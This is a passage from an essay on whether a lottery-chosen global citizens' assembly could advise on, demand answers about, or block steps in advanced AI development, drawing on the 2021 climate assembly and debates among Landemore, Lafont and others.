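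Nobody could enforce most of this in court, and a new government or chief executive might ignore it. The sanction is public embarrassment, which works better on a company that sells to consumers than on a government that controls its press. For a question about limits on AI, the organisers should approach all the leading American and Chinese developers, the governments of both countries, Switzerland as host of the summit and Britain as president of the G20. Four signatures would be a good result for a first attempt. The organisers should publish the names of everyone who signs or declines.

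The assembly also needs information from the signatories during its work. Halfway through, members could send their draft ideas to every signatory and ask which decisions are still open and what would make each idea unworkable. The signatories would have a week to answer, and the organisers would publish the answers so that nobody could lobby members privately. This would have helped the 2021 assembly with coal, since officials could have told members what was still in dispute and left them to decide what to recommend.

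### Working inside institutions or campaigning outside

Some of the 2021 organisers preferred to influence public opinion. One told the evaluators that the aim was "not to inform a political chamber" but to create a political climate. They had a point, since officials who have promised nothing find it harder to ignore a document that voters know about.

The 2021 assembly did not reach many voters. Curato and colleagues found 56 online articles about it in English, in 20 countries. Of these, 84% focused on the assembly itself, so many readers would have learned that it existed but not much about what it recommended. Organisers provided 34% of the views reported in the articles, and assembly members only 8%. The assembly's Twitter account had 2,225 followers. The search missed coverage in other languages, but it is hard to believe that so little publicity put pressure on any minister. The organisers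 blamed a lack of time for the limited coverage, and some community hosts said they needed help approaching journalists.

The Global Citizens' Assembly now wants to combine both approaches. According to an article for Democracy Without Borders, it hopes to influence global negotiations while encouraging people to act themselves, and it aims for 10 million participants a year by 2030. But the two approaches can conflict. Conway-Lamb and colleagues distinguish assemblies that support the existing system by advising it from those that disrupt it by challenging it from outside. They conclude that the 2021 assembly struggled to do either because it wanted the UN's recognition too much to challenge it and was too independent to advise it.

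For an assembly on AI, the organisers could work privately with officials and companies first and campaign publicly after members vote. Before the vote, they should secure promises and find out which decisions are open. Campaigning publicly at this stage would make them look as if they knew the answer in advance. After the vote, they should campaign hard for replies to the recommendations, but leave arguing for the recommendations to members who want to do it. A fisherman from Indonesia who explains on national television why he voted for limits on AI will probably persuade more people than a spokesperson in London.

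This work needs its own budget. Two people who know AI diplomacy and one who works with the press, each at an assumed $60,000 for a year, would cost $180,000, nearly a fifth of the 2021 assembly's funding. The organisers should keep at least half of that sum for the months after the final session, because the replies won't arrive until then and the funders may have moved on.

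## Whether the assembly could have authority

A government can promise to answer an assembly's recommendations without promising to follow them. Whether it should follow them is a question about authority. People use the word "authority" in at least three senses.

### A right to bind, a claim to an answer and symbolic value

A football referee has the right to bind players, who must accept a penalty even when they are sure it is a mistake. An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the state, usually has a claim only to an answer. Ministries can reject the findings but have to explain why. A minute's silence has symbolic value because it shows who matters to the people taking part, though it doesn't oblige anyone to change a policy.

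| | Evidence that an assembly has it | The 2021 and 2026 assemblies |
|---|---|---|
| Right to bind | Governments and companies that lose a vote comply, and accept that they should | None |
| Claim to an answer | Those who dislike a recommendation still reply with reasons, and face criticism at home if they don't | Speaking slots and endorsements, but no duty to reply |
| Symbolic value | People who took no part know about the assembly, and other institutions cite or copy it | Some, though few people heard of the first one |

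A company's compliance with an assembly's recommendation doesn't prove that the assembly has a right to bind the company. A company that stops training a model because its customers object is responding to the market, even if an assembly recommended the same thing.

The organisers of the 2021 assembly made modest claims for it. According to a glossary that Curato and colleagues adapted from the organisers' own, members "represented only themselves", although together they approximated the world's population. This description is honest but hard to reconcile with any claim that the assembly spoke for humanity.

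### The case for authority

John Dryzek and two colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly in 2011 as an alternative to an elected world parliament. They thought it could advise on particular issues and complement existing institutions, so they weren't claiming a right to rule for it. In *Towards Global Cooperation*, Vlerick considers their best argument to be that people chosen by lottery can think about the long term. Politicians negotiate with the next election in mind, and dictators worry about being overthrown. Assembly members have neither concern, and they have to justify their views to people from other countries.

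Vlerick's main evidence is World Wide Views, the day of climate discussions in 76 countries in 2015. Seventy-nine percent of participants wanted their country to take strong measures even if others didn't. That is encouraging for an assembly on AI, where each side fears that the other will race ahead. But participants gave up nothing by saying so, and they talked only to people from their own country.

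Landemore's more radical argument implies that an assembly chosen by lottery could make laws. *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy* (Landemore, 2017) warns that deliberative democracy could become obsolete if people see it as inseparable from elected representatives, whom many no longer trust. The later book *Open Democracy* argues that a person can represent others without winning an election. Elections favour unusual people, such as the rich or the charismatic, while a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of power.

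Several scholars test this claim in a symposium on the book, introduced by Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard. Daniela Cammack confirms that ancient Athenians saw councillors chosen by lottery as acting on behalf of the whole city. But those councillors answered to a mass meeting that any citizen could attend. A global assembly has no such body above it, so the Athenian example supports Landemore's idea of representation better than it supports giving a global assembly final authority.

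Some defenders argue instead that diverse groups make better decisions. Vlerick cites a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group can beat a group of the best individual problem-solvers, because the best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. In the symposium, Joshua Cohen objects that the model assumes everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution. People who disagree about limits on AI often disagree about this, because some put safety first and others put new medicines first. The model therefore supports asking an assembly for ideas but doesn't show that anyone should obey it.

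### Nobody can vote the members out

Voters can remove a government that makes a bad decision about AI, but assembly members go home after a few months, and nobody can punish them for the result. Vlerick sees this as an advantage because members don't have to please anyone. But the same freedom would protect a member who was careless or had taken a bribe.

Landemore compares members to jurors, who also answer to no electorate. Ethan Leib, a law professor, accepts the comparison but points out that jurors take an oath and work inside a court, where a judge controls the procedure and can often correct a bad result. When researchers asked the 150 members of France's climate convention whom they spoke for, 35% said they spoke only for themselves, and 22 people said they spoke for the public. Leib recommends telling members clearly what their role is, and perhaps having them swear to it.

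A global assembly should have an oath, which is easy to add. But a jury has its power because a legislature granted it and can take it away, and no world legislature exists to do this for a global assembly. The reply to the objection is therefore too weak for an assembly that gives orders, though it is good enough for one that advises, which doesn't need to be removable because anyone can ignore it.

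### Why people who weren't there should accept the result

*Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) makes the most careful argument against giving mini-publics the power to decide. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks democracy requires that people can accept the laws they live under as their own. She considers two reasons for deferring to a mini-public and rejects both.

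One argument for the assembly's authority is that its members have studied the subject and judge it better than everyone else. But experts might judge it better still, and then it is unclear why ordinary people should vote on anything. A second argument is that the members resemble the public. They do at the start, but learning changes their views, as intended. They also disagree with each other. Suppose 70 of 100 members vote to delay more capable AI systems. A patient who hopes that AI will find a treatment can't assume "I would have voted with the 70", because 30 people heard the same evidence and voted the other way.

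If the patient reads the arguments and is persuaded, there is no problem, but Lafont points out that the patient is then relying on their own judgement and not on the assembly's authority.

In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, Goodin replies that Lafont's standard is too high if it requires everybody to agree. People often rely on others, but not blindly, because they decide for themselves whom to trust and how far. Someone might trust an assembly on whether AI companies' safety tests are adequate but not on how much risk is acceptable. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont answers by distinguishing political, reflective and informational deference, and still prefers mini-publics that stimulate public debate to ones that make decisions.

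Goodin is right about how people form opinions, but this doesn't settle who may make binding decisions. A person can stop trusting an adviser at any time, whereas the assembly's binding decisions would apply even to people who had stopped trusting it or never did.

British Columbia shows that voters may defer little to an assembly. Most voters backed the assembly's proposed voting system in 2005, but the majority was too small for it to pass. In the symposium, Christopher Achen notes that voters clearly rejected electoral reform in two later referendums, when there was more publicity and they were better informed. He is also sceptical about Ireland, where polls showed majorities for same-sex marriage and legal abortion before the referendums. The assemblies may have helped politicians to act but changed few voters' minds.

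Lafont would keep mini-publics and lists several uses for them. She thinks the "anticipatory" use could do most for democracy. An assembly looks into a subject that most people don't know they should care about, such as a trade agreement that governments are negotiating in secret, and warns the public about what is at stake. Most people have heard of AI, but few know which officials are discussing limits on it or what those officials are offering each other. An assembly could do a lot of good by telling the public about these discussions.

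### A hundred people and eight billion

Each member of a 100-person assembly would represent about 80 million people, but any parliament for eight billion people would have a similar ratio. Who agrees to take part is a bigger problem. Achen reports that 80% of the people drawn for Iceland's assembly refused, as did well over 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, well-educated people held more than double their proportional share of the seats. Quotas can correct the share of graduates, as they largely did in 2021, but they can't correct for volunteers being more willing than other people to attend long meetings.

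Defenders of an assembly can reply that the alternatives are worse. Lafont, despite her objections, accepts that mini-publics resemble the population better than courts, expert committees or political elites do. That is a good reason to listen to an assembly alongside these bodies, but it doesn't show that the resemblance is close enough for the assembly to override them.

The organisers' influence raises a similar difficulty, because they choose the question and most of the experts, and different choices might produce a different result. Civil servants influence parliaments similarly, but a parliament can dismiss a minister and change its own agenda. Assembly members should at least be able to reject the question and refuse to make a recommendation. For a decision with serious consequences, it would be better to hold two assemblies, with different organisers and briefings, and to act only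 if both reach the same conclusion.

The idea may also look foreign to many of those it is meant to represent. One community host in 2021 called the vocabulary around the assembly "global north terms". Landemore partly answers this by citing the historian of democracy David Stasavage, who found early forms of democracy in many parts of the world that owed nothing to Greece and didn't rely on elections. But people in those places didn't design the global assembly, and Europeans held most of the seats in the group that ran it. Letting hosts in Africa and Asia redesign the procedure would answer the complaint better than citing this history.

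### States that never agreed and members who can't speak freely

International law binds states mainly because they have agreed to it, and no state has agreed to obey an assembly of 100 strangers. Supporters often reply that people in Peru or Kenya never agreed to let a few companies develop advanced AI either. This is a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't give the assembly any authority, because the companies and the assembly can both lack permission. Like a newspaper, an assembly that only publishes advice doesn't need governments' consent.

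The objection that repressive states could pressure their members applies even if the assembly only gives advice. Vlerick estimates that about 3 billion people live under non-democratic governments, so roughly 38 of 100 members would come from these countries. Secret ballots protect their votes up to a point, and the organisers can also check whether a proposal would have a majority without those votes. If 89 members support a proposal, at least 51 of them must come from democratic countries, which is a majority of the whole assembly even if every other vote was the result of pressure. A proposal with 70 votes might have only 32 from democratic countries, which is short of a majority.

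This test is deliberately harsh, because most people in these countries would probably vote as they liked on most questions. It also can't detect the more likely harm, that members keep quiet during discussion and others never hear their arguments. An assembly should therefore never present its text as the free opinion of people in a country where they couldn't speak safely.

### AI localism

Stefaan Verhulst, co-founder of the research centre GovLab, and Claudia Chwalisz, founder of DemocracyNext, would spend the money elsewhere. They wrote *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) before the Paris AI summit, when several groups were proposing a global assembly. Such an assembly "sounds like a great idea on the surface", they write, but no public authority "with teeth" exists at the global level. They cite the seven vague points of the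 2021 declaration and say it is hard to find any concrete effect beyond the experience of those who took part.

They call their alternative AI localism. Cities, regions and countries would hold their own assemblies on how to use AI, for four reasons:

- Local people know how AI affects their own hospitals, schools and transport.
- They are more likely to trust a process they can see and influence.
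- A community that has been part of the decision is more likely to accept the technology.
- A local assembly can work with officials who are able to carry out its proposals.

Much of this is convincing. A city council can change the rules for AI in its schools next year, and parents will notice whether it does. The 2021 declaration is weaker evidence for the argument, since the narrower question asked in 2026 led to more specific proposals. Chwalisz leads an organisation that promotes assemblies connected to public institutions, so she, like the advocates of a global assembly, has an interest in where the money goes.

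The best reply is that some decisions about AI mostly affect people outside the country that makes them. Suppose a company wants to train a more capable system in a country with 4% of the world's people. The system would bring benefits worth $60 billion, half of them in that country. It would also carry a risk of disaster with an expected cost of $100 billion, spread evenly over the world's people. A national assembly that counted only its own citizens' interests would compare a $30 billion gain with a $4 billion expected cost and approve the system, even though the world would lose an expected $40 billion.

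Members of a national assembly might care about foreigners too, but nobody from abroad would be there to remind them. Verhulst and Chwalisz themselves want several layers of governance, with local assemblies informing global rules, so the disagreement is mostly about what to fund first. A global assembly makes sense for deciding on limits for the most capable systems, but it makes very little sense for deciding how schools use AI.

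### Would the public accept it?

There is more evidence on lottery-chosen assemblies within countries than on global ones. The Orbital, a newsletter on global governance, cites research in 15 countries that found "strong public support" for assemblies chosen by lottery. But it is easier for people to approve of such assemblies in general than to accept a recommendation they dislike. People who want faster AI development would probably think less of an assembly that recommended limits, and people who agreed with the recommendation might be angry if governments ignored it.

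Other surveys are about global institutions in general. For *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022) surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents compared imaginary versions of the UN that differed in several ways at once, a method called conjoint analysis. According to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the differences included how delegates get their posts, how binding decisions are and how the UN enforces them. If, for example, versions with binding decisions won 55% of their comparisons and versions without them won 45%, the researchers would conclude that binding decisions made a version more attractive.

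The researchers found widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its member states, and for giving control to bodies that represent citizens more directly. But people's preferences also depended on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. This is a problem for an assembly with seats in proportion to population. The United States, one of the two countries whose cooperation matters most, has a veto in the UN Security Council but would have only four or five seats out of 100 in the assembly.

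Ghassim, in *New Oxford/Dublin research*, reports majority support for "much stronger and more democratic global governance" in a later international survey. Ghassim has also argued publicly for global citizens' assemblies, which is a good reason to look closely at the survey questions, though not to reject the data. Choosing between two designs in a survey is also much easier than obeying the resulting institution when its decisions hurt.

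None of these studies shows how people around the world would react to a lottery-chosen assembly on AI. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply with an experiment. They would first ask 1,000 people in each of ten countries whether they want limits on AI. They would then tell a random half that a global assembly had recommended limits and the other half that it had rejected them, and ask everyone whether their government should comply with the decision, reply to it or ignore it. The most useful number would be the share of people who dislike the decision but still want their government to comply. If it is 15%, the assembly has no prospect of gaining the right to bind governments. If most of the people who dislike the decision at least want a reply, the assembly has a good claim to one. The researchers should tell participants afterwards that the assembly was invented.

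### An assembly that advises

An advisory assembly needs little agreement beyond that of its members, hosts and funders, and of any governments that could stop people from taking part. It could also have official status. The Orbital describes a 2026 proposal to use Article 22 of the UN Charter, which lets the General Assembly create subsidiary bodies. Under the proposal, a common secretariat would help any UN body convene its own citizens' assembly, including on AI. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so neither the United States nor China could block this alone. But the General Assembly generally can't order states to do anything, and it can't give a subsidiary body a power it doesn't have itself.

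Governments would follow the assembly's advice only if it persuaded them or their voters. Vlerick expects an assembly to gain influence as people come to see it as fair, which could take "a considerable number of iterations". He describes other advocates' plan for national and regional assemblies of 50 to 1,500 people, followed by a global one of 800. The advocates estimate that each round would cost 4 million euros. If all 193 UN members held an assembly of 50 people, that budget would come to about 400 euros per person, less than the stipend alone in 2021. Repeating the process often enough to build trust would therefore cost far more than the plan assumes.

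Landemore hopes that a global text on AI would become binding in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments invoke it, campaigners cite it and violating it damages a state's reputation. The comparison has two weaknesses. Governments adopted the declaration themselves in 1948, with 48 votes in favour and none against. The two treaties that turned most of it into binding law came into force only in 1976, while AI companies release new models every few months. Landemore also suggests that countries that refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or computer chips. That might work, but the governments that control the chips would have to apply the pressure, because the assembly would have no power to do so.

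A company can easily use an advisory assembly as cover by sponsoring it, praising the members and carrying on as before. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports that a speaker asked whether deliberation an organisation commissions about itself can ever be real oversight, or is only a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. One way for organisers to tell the difference is to ask the company beforehand which result would change its plans. If it can't name one, they should turn down its support.

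### An assembly that governments must answer

A duty to answer the assembly would bind only the governments and companies that accept it, so it doesn't need universal agreement. Ten countries could start without the United States or China. The quickest way to create the duty is a signed promise. A national law would be stronger because it would still apply after a change of government. Under such a law, a court could order a minister to publish an overdue reply, though it couldn't ensure that the reply was good.

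Most of the objections above don't apply to this kind of authority. Members don't need to be removable, because they don't decide anything. States keep their sovereignty. People outside the assembly don't have to defer to it, and the published reasons help them make up their own minds, as Lafont wants. The claim to an explanation rests on a principle most people accept, that those who impose a risk on others owe them one. Everyone exposed to the risk has this claim, not just the 100 members, but a company such as OpenAI can't answer eight billion people individually.

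The likely failure is that a government "welcomes" every recommendation and commits itself to none. Since the 1990s, British companies have had to follow a code of good management or explain why they don't, and researchers have found that many of the explanations are similarly empty standard phrases. Officials might also lobby the organisers for a question whose answers would suit them. Assembly members should be able to mark a reply as inadequate and send it back once, and national parliaments could then question the minister.

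Parliaments are also useful partners because, as Democracy Without Borders' *Global citizens' assemblies* argues, elected bodies and lottery-chosen ones can check each other, as in Ireland's sequence of assembly, parliament and referendum. Members of parliament in several countries could agree to debate the same recommendation on AI in the same month. Each parliament could still reject it, but would have to do so publicly.

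### An assembly that can block a step in AI development

A global assembly could be given the power to stop companies from training systems above an agreed level of capability until it had approved the safeguards. At a minimum, the American and Chinese governments would have to agree, because a block in only one country would give the other the lead. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and opponents would probably challenge in court any law that gave this power to a mostly foreign panel. Companies could voluntarily accept the assembly's decisions, but each would be tempted to withdraw as soon as a rival got ahead.

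The assembly couldn't enforce its own decision. To enforce it, governments would need inspectors, control over large stocks of chips, and penalties high enough to deter violations. If they had all this and agreed on how to use it, they might not see why they needed an assembly. The most plausible reason is Landemore and Tang's idea that the assembly could serve as a witness both sides trust, but two rival governments would have to trust it with a great deal.

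The assembly would also be an obvious target for bribery and threats. If 55 of 100 members wanted to block a system and a simple majority was enough, a company could defeat the block by bribing five of them with $1 million each. That $5 million is very little if a delay would cost the company hundreds of millions, but for someone who earns ten dollars a day, $1 million is about 270 years' income. Threats would cost even less. Courts protect jurors by keeping them anonymous or isolated when necessary, but the public would be less likely to trust an assembly that worked in secret.

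Approval could be as dangerous as a block. A company could advertise its system as the choice of the world's people. If the system then caused a disaster, the company would blame the assembly, whose members would no longer be there to answer for the decision. A government could also support a block to delay a foreign competitor while its own laboratories continued working in secret.

Even Landemore's theory doesn't clearly justify this power. In reply to critics in the symposium, she writes that mass referendums are necessary for the legitimacy of the whole system, but nobody can hold one for the whole world. Lafont, however, doesn't rule out letting mini-publics share power with institutions that voters don't control directly, such as courts.

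A power to delay would fit that exception better than a veto. The British House of Lords, which is not elected, can hold up most laws for about a year, after which the elected chamber can pass them anyway. A global assembly could similarly delay a new system for six months if two separately organised panels each voted for it by a two-thirds majority. The governments concerned would then have to allow or forbid the system and give their reasons, so elected politicians, at least in the United States, would remain responsible for the decision. Bribery would remain a danger because, although a company would have to bribe members of both panels to delay a rival's system, it could prevent a delay by swaying members of just one. People could die during the delay if the system would have helped to find a treatment, so governments should be able to end it early in an emergency. This arrangement would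 need new laws in both the United States and China, and neither is likely to pass them until several advisory assemblies have earned some trust.
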